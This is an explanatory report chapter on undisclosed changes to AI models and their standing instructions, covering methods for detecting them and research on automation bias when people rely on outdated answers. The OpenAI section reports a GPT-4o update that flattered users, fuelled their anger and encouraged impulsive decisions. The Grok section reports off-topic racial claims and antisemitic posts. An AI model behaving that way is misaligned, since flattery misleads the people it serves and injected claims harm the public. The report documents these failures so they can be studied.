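Anthropic promises to keep the same model behind a given ID, but that promise doesn't cover the standing instructions in its own apps. Server faults can also change a model's answers. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026).

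An AI service can change the model behind a name even when the name includes a version number. On January 29, 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected the name Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model about twice the size. Together AI recorded the change in its public changelog, but a customer who didn't read it could easily have missed the switch.

### Did GPT-4 get worse?

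In the summer of 2023, many users were convinced that GPT-4 had become worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the first widely noticed measurements. They put the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found both large improvements and large declines.

In a test of 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the tests without any editing fell from 52 percent in March to 10 percent in June. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, and a Python interpreter can't read those marks. When Chen and colleagues removed everything that wasn't code, the success rate was 52 percent in March and 70 percent in June, so the newer version was better at solving these problems.

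In another test, GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether a number is prime fell from 84 percent in the March version to 51 percent in the June version. The March version followed the prompt's instruction to think step by step, but the June version mostly gave a one-word answer and classified nearly every number as not prime. Half of the numbers were prime, so the June version was right about half the time. Without the instruction, the March version scored only 60 percent.

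Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that these results showed a change in behavior rather than a loss of ability. A model acquires most of its abilities in a long and expensive first phase of training, which developers don't repeat. Cheaper fine-tuning afterwards affects which of these abilities it displays. They also pointed out that the original test used only prime numbers. When they tried 500 non-prime numbers, the March version called almost all of them prime, so it seemed to be guessing too.

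Chen and colleagues' figure of 84 percent comes from a later version of the test that includes both primes and non-primes. It is probably compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's result, because the two tests used different non-primes. Chen and colleagues picked theirs at random, so many were even or ended in 5, which the March version checked for. Narayanan and Kapoor left out all numbers with a factor below 30. The June version probably lost this useful check, but there is little evidence that the March version could handle the harder numbers.

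The objection is right about ability, but it doesn't help a customer whose software stops working. If only 10 percent of the model's code answers will run, a program that sends them straight to an interpreter fails 90 percent of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this and add that OpenAI kept its dated versions available for only a few months. Format can also make an update look better than it is. GPT-4's score on questions that required searching Wikipedia rose from 1 to 38 percent, partly because the March version had often ignored the search program's required format.

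The March and June versions had separate names, and customers could choose between them. The study therefore shows how much an update can change, but not whether a provider secretly changed a model that was supposed to stay the same.

### A test that needs one token

Testing for secret changes means asking the same questions again and again, which gets expensive. One project that ran a benchmark on five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a much cheaper method. It uses log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens (words or parts of words). The test works like this:

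1. Send the letter "x" to the endpoint. Request one token of output and the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Endpoints that support this return between 5 and 20 of them.
2. Repeat the request several times. The numbers fluctuate even if nobody has changed anything, partly because servers process requests in batches and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the arithmetic.
3. Do the same at a later date, and calculate each token's average log probability for both dates. If a token is missing from a response, use the lowest value in that response.
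4. Calculate the difference between the two averages for each token, ignoring the sign, and average these differences over all *n* tokens:

   *S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

5. Shuffle the responses from both dates into two random groups and recalculate *S*. Do this many times. If random groups almost never produce an *S* as large as the real one, something has probably changed.

Suppose three tokens average −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 in June and −0.6, −1.1 and −4.0 in July. Then *S* = (0.1 + 0.1 + 1.0)/3 = 0.4. The shuffling shows whether 0.4 exceeds the usual fluctuation.

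The letter "x" works even though it is unrelated to whatever the provider changed, because further training typically alters all of a model's weights slightly. The researchers tested the method on 290 slightly altered copies of five small open models, and it could often detect a single step of additional training. Its average AUROC was 0.92, compared with 0.88 for a method that uses 100 algebra questions and 0.67 for one that compares longer pieces of text. The first two scores are too close to be sure which method is more accurate. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly monitoring for a year would cost $0.14 with the new method, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with the longer texts.

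Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They counted an endpoint as changed only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, a stricter rule than they had used in the laboratory. The monitoring covered 42.8 endpoint-years, or about 375,000 hourly comparisons, so an ordinary 1 percent significance level would have produced about 3,700 false alarms.

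They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, 34 of them affecting open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Most of the endpoints served such models, but that doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. Assuming the closed models were those served by OpenAI, xAI and Azure, open-weight endpoints had about 1.1 suspected changes a year each, compared with 0.3 for closed ones. This might surprise customers, since the published weights of an open model don't change, but many companies host these models, and each chooses its own software and precision.

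The 19 OpenAI endpoints had no suspected changes. One of them was a dated version of GPT-4o that the researchers tracked from June to December 2025. This is some evidence that dated versions can be stable in practice, though the strict rule would have missed small changes.

The researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. So nobody has confirmed what happened in these cases.

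### Testing without log probabilities

Only 23 percent of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log probabilities. B3IT, the method in the 2026 paper by Chauvin and colleagues, needs only the text of the answers. It uses *border inputs*, which are prompts where two tokens are almost tied as the most likely answer.

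At a *temperature* of zero, a setting that removes deliberate randomness, a model should always pick the most likely token. When two tokens are tied, tiny fluctuations in the arithmetic determine which one the model picks, so the answer varies. Even a small change to the model usually breaks the tie, after which the answer no longer varies.

To find border inputs, the researchers send many one-token prompts three times each and keep those that get more than one answer. They then send each of these 50 times to record the usual mixture of answers. Later checks use five border inputs with three requests each. One would not be enough, because if two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model gives the same answer three times in a row with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4. For all five, the probability is (1/4)⁵, or about 1 in 1,000.

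The researchers found at least one border input on 78 percent of the 131 endpoints they searched. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Independent evidence confirms one of these, Together AI's switch from Mistral to Ministral. The rate of change was higher than in the earlier study, but the trial was too short and the endpoints too different to conclude that changes are becoming more common.

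Neither method shows what changed or whether it matters. A new chip can set off the same alarm as a new model. In one of the 37 cases, the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, which probably reflects a superficial change in how the provider converts numbers into text. Both tests would also miss a change that shortened the answers without affecting the first token. An alarm is mainly a reason to run a larger test on the questions that matter to the customer.

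Analyzing longer texts can reveal a little more. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compares features such as emotional tone and variety of vocabulary. This can tell different models apart and gives some idea of how the writing has changed, but the researchers generated thousands of texts from each model.

### Whether customers get the model they pay for

These tests compare an endpoint with its own past behavior, so they can't detect that a provider has served a cheaper model than the one advertised from the first day. To detect that, an auditor has to compare the endpoint with a trusted copy of the advertised model, which is possible for open-weight models but usually not for closed ones.

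*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined how well such audits work. The hardest substitute to detect was a *quantized* copy, which stores the same weights with fewer digits to save memory. Programs trained to tell the original models' text from that of the quantized copies were right around 50 percent of the time, the same as guessing. Asking the model what it was didn't help either. Models often correctly gave their family name and developer, but they gave reliable technical details less than 5 percent of the time.

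Benchmark scores were mostly too similar to distinguish a model from its quantized copy. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2 on a general knowledge test, and its quantized copy scored 77.8. Customers may therefore lose very little from quantization, which is a reason to worry less about it. But the smaller Llama-3-8B fell from 20 to 15 percent on a mathematics test when quantized, so the loss isn't always negligible.

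A dishonest provider could also use the substitute model for only some requests. In one statistical test, detection was no better than chance when 20 percent of the answers were replaced. Log probabilities were the strongest evidence available from software, but Cai and colleagues found that they vary between machines, and providers can stop supplying them. The researchers prefer using a secure area of the chip to certify which model is running. In their test, this reduced the server's output by less than 3 percent under heavy load. Customers can't install it themselves, so the provider has to cooperate.

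The study shows that providers could substitute models without much risk of discovery. It doesn't show how many of them do.

### OpenAI's update to GPT-4o

Outside tests mostly examine the API endpoints that AI companies offer developers. But many consequential changes happen in the companies' own apps, and the companies are usually the best source of information about those changes.

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. Staff changed the model's standing instructions late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

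OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the likely cause. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory, and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they seem to have weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check, since people sometimes give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.

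The new model did well in automated tests before its release, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to rely on the test results and the user trial. Such a trial has the same weakness as training on user ratings, because if people like flattery, both will favor a flattering model.

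OpenAI didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the effects to be fairly subtle. Chief executive Sam Altman did write that it had improved the model's "intelligence and personality", the technology news site The Decoder reported at the time, but users had no useful description of what had changed. OpenAI had earlier attributed its thin release notes to a shortage of methods for tracking and describing subtle changes. After the rollback, it promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

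### Grok's altered instructions

In May 2025, the Grok chatbot on the social network X suddenly began adding remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa to answers on unrelated subjects, without any new training. xAI, the company that makes Grok, said someone had made an unauthorized change to the chatbot's standing instructions at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14, bypassing the review process. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the company's statement, which didn't identify the person or give the wording of the change.

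It was the second such incident that year. In February, Grok had briefly ignored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had changed the instructions without approval, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. After the May incident, xAI promised stricter reviews and round-the-clock monitoring and began publishing Grok's instructions on GitHub, a website for sharing code.

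In July, Grok started posting antisemitic messages. This time xAI blamed an update to other code for bringing back old instructions that the company no longer meant to use. The instructions were active for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Knight Capital's failure was similar, in that an update reactivated old code that was still in the system.

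xAI tested the instructions piece by piece to find the ones responsible. One of them, which Willison (2025) quoted, told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". But Willison couldn't find this line anywhere in the history of the published instructions. xAI was copying them to GitHub by hand, so the public record could differ from what Grok was using. The Boston hospital's handwritten log of rule changes had the same defect. Publishing the instructions still helped, because without a public history nobody outside xAI could have noticed the discrepancy. Willison's suggestion was to publish each change automatically when it takes effect.

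### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026, users complained for weeks that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced the complaints to three separate changes:

- On March 4 Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning from "high" to "medium", because some users were waiting too long for answers, as The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* explains.
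- A change meant to make caching more efficient caused the tool to lose some of its earlier reasoning. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.
- On April 16 Anthropic added an instruction to write shorter answers. Combined with other changes to the instructions, it made the code worse, and the company removed it on April 20.

None of these altered the model's weights, so a date-stamped model version alone wouldn't have prevented them. They also didn't affect Anthropic's endpoints for developers, so testing those endpoints wouldn't have detected them.

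The changes affected different groups of users at different times, which made the problem look like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic started investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Its own tests and everyday use of the tool didn't reproduce the problems. The company knew about every change and still needed weeks to find the cause, so users had little chance of finding it themselves.

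Public status pages don't solve this, because a company can post a notice only after it recognises that there might be a problem. On October 27, 2026, for example, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) warned developers of a possible fault in one model, initially without giving a cause.

### Right answers that become wrong

An update can do harm even when it makes a model better on average, because the model may wrongly answer some questions it answered correctly before. Each such question is a *negative flip*.

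Suppose the agency has 1,000 test questions, and an update raises the assistant's accuracy from 90 to 92 percent, or from 900 correct answers to 920. If 30 of the old correct answers are now wrong (negative flips), the assistant must have corrected 50 of its old mistakes to gain 20 overall. Of the 80 answers that are wrong after the update, 30 used to be right.

Comparing an AI assistant's accuracy before and after an update doesn't show how many negative flips occurred, meaning questions the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. On a test of 1,000 questions, accuracy could rise from 90 to 92 percent with no negative flips, or with as many as 80 if the new version corrects all 100 of the old mistakes. Negative flips matter because staff may have stopped checking the kinds of questions that the old version always got right.

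Chen and colleagues give enough information to estimate the number of flips in one real case. GPT-4's score on questions from the US medical licensing exam fell from 86.6 to 82.4 percent between the two versions, and 12.2 percent of its answers changed. If *n* is the percentage of negative flips and *p* the percentage of corrected mistakes, then

*n* − *p* = 4.2 and *n* + *p* ≤ 12.2.

The second line is an inequality because some answers may have changed from one wrong option to another. It follows that *n* is between 4.2 and 8.2 percent. Some of these flips may be due to chance, since 3 to 7 percent of GPT-3.5's answers changed without any update when the researchers asked it the same survey questions twice. GPT-4 also had negative flips in a test with visual puzzles, even though its overall score rose by about 2 points.

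Announced releases can have the same effect. Futurism's *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT* reports that Altman admitted OpenAI had "screwed up" GPT-5.2's writing after concentrating on reasoning and programming. But a customer who knows about a release can compare the old and new answers before switching, if the old version is still available or the customer has saved its answers.

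### Whether providers should give notice

Providers have good reasons to change their models often, and some changes are urgent. When someone finds a way around a model's safety training, every day of delay gives more people the chance to use it. Chen and colleagues found that one well-known trick for getting GPT-4 to answer harmful questions worked 78 percent of the time on the March version and 31 percent on the June version. Customers who stayed with the March version kept the weakness. Detailed advance notice of such a fix could help attackers, and a long notice period would have kept the sycophantic GPT-4o in use when OpenAI needed to remove it.

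Providers also adjust their software and hardware constantly to make them faster or cheaper. If they announced every adjustment, customers would probably stop reading the announcements.

The main problem for users is that they build on behavior they have observed. "You'll begin to trust a certain kind of behavior," the computer scientist Vishal Misra said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, and then the behavior changes without users' knowledge. Developers may have to rewrite instructions they tuned for the old model, and they can't start until they discover the change. Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 was getting worse but thought the lack of release notes might be the more important issue, because developers can't build dependable software on a service that changes in undocumented ways.

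Providers have strong arguments against long notice periods and detailed descriptions of security fixes, but much weaker ones against a short, dated notice at the time of the change. This wouldn't delay a fix, and providers could disclose that the model's safety training had changed without explaining how to exploit the old version.

Deciding which changes are large enough to announce is harder. A rule that covered only important changes would depend on the provider's judgment, and OpenAI expected the effects of its April 2025 update to be subtle. It might be better to require providers to announce every intentional change to the weights, standing instructions or default settings, but not routine server maintenance. This rule wouldn't have revealed the caching bug in Claude Code or the unauthorized edits to Grok, but with it the benefits agency would have known in November that it needed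 to rerun its 200 questions.

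## Why people rely on outdated answers and what makes them check

Notices that a model has changed, dates on documents, and expressions of uncertainty in a chatbot's answers are useful only if people act on them.

In the invented benefits case, a caseworker who uses the assistant every day may have checked its income limits carefully at first. The figures were right each time, so after a few weeks she stopped. That was a sensible use of her time, and it did no harm while the limits stayed the same. When they changed on October 1, the assistant's replies looked the same as before, so she had no reason to start checking again.

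### Following wrong advice and missing what isn't flagged

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In a *commission error*, someone follows wrong advice, like the caseworker who turns a family away because of last year's limit. In an *omission error*, someone misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, like a doctor who forgets a thyroid test because the amiodarone alert no longer appears.

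Omission errors are harder to guard against because a missing alert looks the same as an all-clear. Suppose that 5 percent of prescriptions contain a dangerous mistake, and that working alerts catch 90 percent of these and never give a false alarm. When no alert appears, the chance of a mistake is

(0.05 × 0.1) / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95),

or about 0.5 percent. If the rule behind the alert stops working, the chance is the full 5 percent. A doctor who has learned from experience that silence is safe now faces ten times the risk without knowing it.

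*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews earlier experiments to explain why people stop checking automated systems. It found that complacency, the failure to monitor a system closely enough, occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. The review also attributes automation bias partly to attention. Busy people can easily neglect to monitor a system that is nearly always right.

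In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues examined a system's first failure after a long run of correct operation. Stale knowledge often causes this kind of failure, because the system's answers were correct until the facts changed.

Experience may even make an outdated answer more convincing than a fabricated one, because it is familiar. A caseworker who has quoted $2,680 for a year will recognise the number, and a doctor who trained under an old guideline will remember its advice.

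### An experiment with faulty prescription alerts

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both kinds of error. They asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe drugs for nine invented patients, using a simulated hospital program. Each patient's list contained one clearly unsafe prescription. A pharmacist rated one of the nine as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant.

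For three patients, the program had no alerts. For another three, it warned about the unsafe prescription. For the last three, it didn't warn about the unsafe prescription and wrongly warned against a safe one. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check with the built-in drug reference. The students could open the reference directly from each alert.

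| Share of cases in which the student | No alerts | Correct alerts | Faulty alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the unsafe prescription | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out a safe drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The students missed far more unsafe prescriptions with faulty alerts than with none. One likely reason is that when the program had no alerts, the researchers told the students so and advised them to use the reference to find errors. A hospital can't give its doctors that advice when it doesn't know an alert has stopped working.

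These results don't mean that hospitals should switch off their alerts. If the rates in the table held for any mixture of correct and faulty alerts, the program would reduce missed errors as long as it worked in more than 41 percent of cases ((77.8 − 49.1) / (77.8 − 8.3)). But the rates probably change with the mixture. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier research in which more accurate systems led to more automation bias, leaving people less able to detect the remaining failures.

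A more accurate system can still be safer overall, even if its users catch a smaller share of its failures. If a system fails in 10 percent of cases and its users catch half of the failures, failures go uncaught in 5 percent of cases. If a better system fails in 2 percent of cases and its users catch only a tenth of the failures, that figure falls to 1.8 percent. But when one of the better system's rules goes out of date, its users will probably miss it.

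The experiment models outdated alerts fairly well. An alert based on a withdrawn guideline can warn doctors against a safe drug, and the broken amiodarone rule left them without a warning they needed. But the 77.8 percent figure may overstate the effect of a missing warning alone, because the faulty program also always gave a false one. A student who had removed the wrong drug might have thought the problem was solved. The students also had little experience of prescribing, and their mistakes couldn't hurt anyone.

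The experiment was also easier than real work with stale knowledge because the drug reference was reliable, and the researchers told the students to trust it over an alert if the two disagreed. A doctor whose reference book is as outdated as the alert can check carefully and still get the wrong answer.

Neither interruptions nor longer case descriptions made automation bias worse, which is surprising if divided attention is the main cause. The researchers suggest that the longer cases may not have been much harder, since students without alerts missed nearly half of the errors in both the longer and shorter cases. But attention can't fully explain the bias, because in some earlier experiments people accepted wrong advice even after opening all the information they needed to reject it, an effect researchers call "looking but not seeing".

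Some evidence also comes from ordinary practice. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of heart recordings that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of the cases, which led to unnecessary drug treatment in 10 percent. Old information wasn't the cause, but the clinicians could have checked the reading against the recording.

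### Doctors given faulty advice by a chatbot

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional sources.

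Half of the doctors received the model's six recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of them. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor belonged to scored the answers. Doctors averaged 84.9 percent with unchanged advice and 73.3 percent with faulty advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

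Only three of the six cases contained errors, so the effect in those cases was probably larger. If the doctors did equally well on the other three, the difference in the altered cases was about 28 points. Reading the advice was also voluntary, and about 70 percent of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is automation bias. Some of the difference may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice. The prescribing experiment is stronger on this point because it measured what students did without alerts. Still, the trial shows that neither the course nor the other sources were enough to protect these doctors from faulty advice.

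The trial is weaker evidence about outdated advice, because the researchers planted errors that a doctor's training and textbooks would presumably contradict. If a system recommended a superseded treatment, both might support the recommendation. Doctors could therefore do worse with outdated advice than with the planted errors, but the trial didn't test that.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a possible remedy on 72 doctors. The doctors received advice from ChatGPT-5.1, with deliberate errors in three of six cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a colored traffic light. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings, which the researchers averaged. Doctors who saw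 these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

Qazi and colleagues suggest that the method could preserve clinical judgment on a large scale. The result is encouraging, though the interval is wide and the trial can't show which of the two cues was responsible. The method would probably help less with outdated advice. If a guideline changes after the training cutoffs of all three rating models, all three may rate the old version as correct, so the doctor would see a green light.

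### When users' knowledge of a system goes out of date

People learn where a system tends to fail and check its answers there. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied what happens to this knowledge when the system changes. In one example, a doctor uses a program that predicts with 95 percent accuracy which patients will have to return to hospital. After a year, she has learned to trust it for elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98 percent accurate but, unknown to the doctor, makes mistakes on elderly patients.

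The researchers tested the idea with a game, which they also describe in a shorter paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. Online workers had to decide whether objects were defective, with help from an AI called Marvin that was right 80 percent of the time. Workers who accepted Marvin's answer gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. If they didn't trust Marvin, they could get the correct answer another way, but they earned nothing for that object.

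Accepting every answer also earned nothing on average, since 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0. To make money, workers had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares. They couldn't learn to judge the objects on their own because the right answers were random.

Halfway through the 150 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 percent. For some workers, the new version made no new errors. For example, if the old version had failed on all blue squares, the new one might fail only on small blue squares. These workers did better than they would have without an update. For others, the new version failed on objects that the old one had got right, and they did worse than they would have without an update. Their results settled again as they learned the new pattern of errors.

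In the worst case, a more accurate AI can lower a worker's earnings. Before the update, a worker who knows exactly where Marvin fails accepts 80 of every 100 answers, all of them right, and earns $3.20. The update raises Marvin's accuracy from 80 to 85 percent, but all 15 of its errors are now among the 80 objects for which the worker trusts it. If the worker doesn't notice, 65 of the accepted answers are right and 15 are wrong, so the worker earns 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents.

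A change in the world can have the same effect as such an update, even if nobody modifies the system. On September 30 the caseworker correctly believes that the assistant is reliable on income limits. The next day the limits change, and both the assistant's table and the caseworker's belief are outdated.

She also gets less feedback than the workers in the game, who found out after every object whether they had been right. A family she wrongly turns away may never come back, so she may never learn of the mistake. The game therefore probably understates how long an outdated belief about a system can last when feedback is poor. It may also overstate how often updates cause trouble, because the researchers designed the new errors.

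Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility by the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In the earlier example with 900 correct answers and 30 negative flips, compatibility is 870/900, or about 97 percent. The researchers trained simple programs to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. Compatibility between the two versions was only 40 to 76 percent.

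These figures are weak evidence about mature products, because an update that is more accurate than the old version can have a compatibility of 40 percent only if the old version was right at most 62.5 percent of the time. But they show that more training data doesn't prevent new errors. The researchers' remedy is to add a penalty during training for mistakes on examples that the old version got right. A moderate penalty made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, while a heavy one could make the new version less accurate.

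*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends this training method to individual users but doesn't replicate the game. Some of its tests use categories of people in a dataset, such as "husband" and "own-child", in place of users, so the results don't show how people react to an update.

Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, had online workers judge, with advice from an AI, whether mushrooms were poisonous or whether borrowers would default on loans. Partway through, the researchers updated the model so that its explanations changed but its advice stayed the same. The workers noticed the change, but the researchers found no reliable effect on how often workers followed the advice. In the loan task, where workers had some knowledge of their own, their reported trust depended on whether the new explanations fitted what they already believed.

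This shows that asking users how much they trust a system can give a misleading picture of their behavior. It doesn't show that people ignore signs of an update, because the workers had no good reason to rely on the advice differently. The effect of prior beliefs is also worrying for outdated answers, because a caseworker who remembers last year's rules may find an explanation based on them more convincing than a correct one.

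### Confident wording

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 Americans to estimate how likely a language model's answers were to be right. The participants saw each question with the model's answer and explanation, but not the probabilities the model assigned to its answers. Those probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The participants' estimates scored about 0.6, only slightly better than guessing.

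Longer explanations made people more confident without making them any better at spotting wrong answers. The phrase "I am not sure" made them less confident. In a simulation based on participants' responses to different wordings, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the model's wording matched its own probabilities.

Matched wording helped participants recognize doubtful answers, but it didn't make their own answers more accurate. In the multiple-choice tests, where participants also gave their own answers, they agreed with the model 82 percent of the time. When they disagreed, they were right in 33 percent of cases and the model was right in 39 percent. Most participants didn't know the subject well enough to find a better answer when they doubted the model's.

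Expressions of doubt should help people more when they can look things up. The larger problem with outdated answers is that the model may not be uncertain about them. Elbadry and colleagues found that nearly a third of the answers that were already out of date at a model's cutoff had lower entropy than a typical correct answer, so a model whose wording matched its probabilities would say "I am sure" when giving them.

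### Sources, dates and reminders

Reminding people to check doesn't seem to help much. The students in the prescribing experiment were clearly told to verify every alert, and they still missed most of the errors that the faulty program didn't flag. Lyell and colleagues report that earlier attempts to reduce automation bias had little success. These included training people about the bias, prompting them to verify, and showing them the system's failures in advance.

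Making answers easier to check looks more promising. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* covers five studies in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. How much they over-relied on it depended on how difficult the task and the explanation were and how much money was at stake. The researchers suggest that some earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because the explanations didn't make the AI's answer easy enough to verify.

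The same reasoning applies to sources. A caseworker can check the limit for a family of four in seconds if the link takes her to the line that states it, rather than to a long policy manual she has to search. But the link has to lead to the current original. If it leads to the old page that the assistant retrieved, she will find $2,680 and become more confident in the wrong answer.

None of these experiments tested a "last updated" label, so they can't show whether a date would have made the father check. The date of the last edit would probably have little effect, since it is a poor guide to whether a fact is still true. A label such as "valid through September 30, 2026" is easier to interpret, because the father only has to compare it with today's date.

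A good test would give several groups the same mix of current and outdated answers and let them consult an official source. Some groups would see no date, some an edit date and some an expiry date. The test would have to count how often people rejected current answers as well as how often they caught outdated ones, because otherwise a label that made people distrust everything would appear to work.

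### What a reviewer needs

Agencies often respond to these problems by having a person approve each decision. If the caseworker checks the assistant's answer against the contractor's table, she will find $2,680 there and confirm it every time, however careful she is. Her review can't catch this error, and it may do harm because the file now shows that a person approved the refusal.

To catch the error, she needs a source that doesn't copy the table, such as USDA's memo. If the table and an unrelated source each have a 5 percent chance of being out of date, the chance that both are is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. If the second source copies the table, the chance stays at 5 percent. For real sources, the chance is usually somewhere in between, because people often fail to update several of them for the same reason.

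She also needs time to open the memo and the authority to hold back a refusal until someone settles the matter. If she lacks that authority, a superior can overrule or ignore a justified doubt. Commanders reportedly set aside warnings about old data before the strike on the school in Minab. A law requiring human review of decisions doesn't by itself give the reviewer the time, the authority or the source.

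Finally, the person checking an answer needs to know what has changed. Knight Capital's staff could intervene, but their repair made things worse because they didn't know which server had the old code. A caseworker who has only a general warning about outdated information has to check everything, but if she knows that the income limits changed on October 1, she can check just those limits.

An agency that can't meet these conditions for every decision can still check a sample against outside sources, but what it samples makes a large difference. The old table gives wrong answers only for families whose income is between the old and new limits. If 2 percent of applicants are in that group, a check of 50 random decisions has a 64 percent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Comparing the table itself with USDA's memo reveals the error immediately.

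Checking decisions is still useful because some faults aren't in the table. The assistant may take its answer from an old page even when the table is right, or the caseworker may apply the right limit to the wrong month. An agency could compare every figure in the table with the official source on the day new limits take effect, then check a sample of complete answers from the following days.

### The cost of checking

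Checking every answer is rarely practical. Suppose the agency's assistant gives 1,000 answers a day, 10 of them outdated, and each check takes four minutes. Checking all 1,000 to find those 10 would take about 67 hours of work a day.

Suppose that software flags suspicious answers, catching 80 percent of the outdated ones but also flagging 10 percent of the rest. It flags 107 answers, 8 outdated and 99 others, which take about 7 hours to check. Under the earlier assumptions that a check costs $5 and a wrongful refusal costs a family $500, a check is worthwhile when the chance that an answer is outdated is above 1 percent. That chance is 7.5 percent for the flagged answers and 0.2 percent for the others, so by this calculation the agency should check only the flagged ones.

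A reviewer checking these flags finds about 12 false alarms for every real error. This can lead to *alert fatigue*, in which people stop paying attention to warnings because most turn out to be unimportant. If she starts checking only one flag in three properly, she will catch fewer than 3 of the 10 outdated answers. Prescribers in *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers* described excessive alerts as disruptive. According to the study, the evidence on the best number and type of alerts is weak, so there is no well-supported figure for how many false alarms people will tolerate.

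Some common remedies make it more work to disagree with the system. *An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* lists several recommendations from earlier work, including a written reason whenever clinicians override a recommendation, regular audit trails and an independent second check for high-risk decisions. Written reasons create a useful record, and many overrides of the same rule could reveal that it is out of date. But if accepting the advice takes much less work than explaining why it was rejected, a busy nurse has a reason to accept it. The second check avoids this problem if it applies whether or not the first clinician agreed with the system.

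Checking is more worthwhile than these daily figures suggest because outdated facts cause repeated errors. Unlike a random slip, which affects one answer, an old income limit causes the same error for every family in the same range until somebody replaces it. If the caseworker can report the first wrong refusal to the contractor who maintains the table, and the contractor corrects it, that one check prevents all the later errors. If she can only correct the case in front of her, she or a colleague will have to catch the same mistake again the next day.

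## The Minab school strike: an old record, a lost correction and a trusted system

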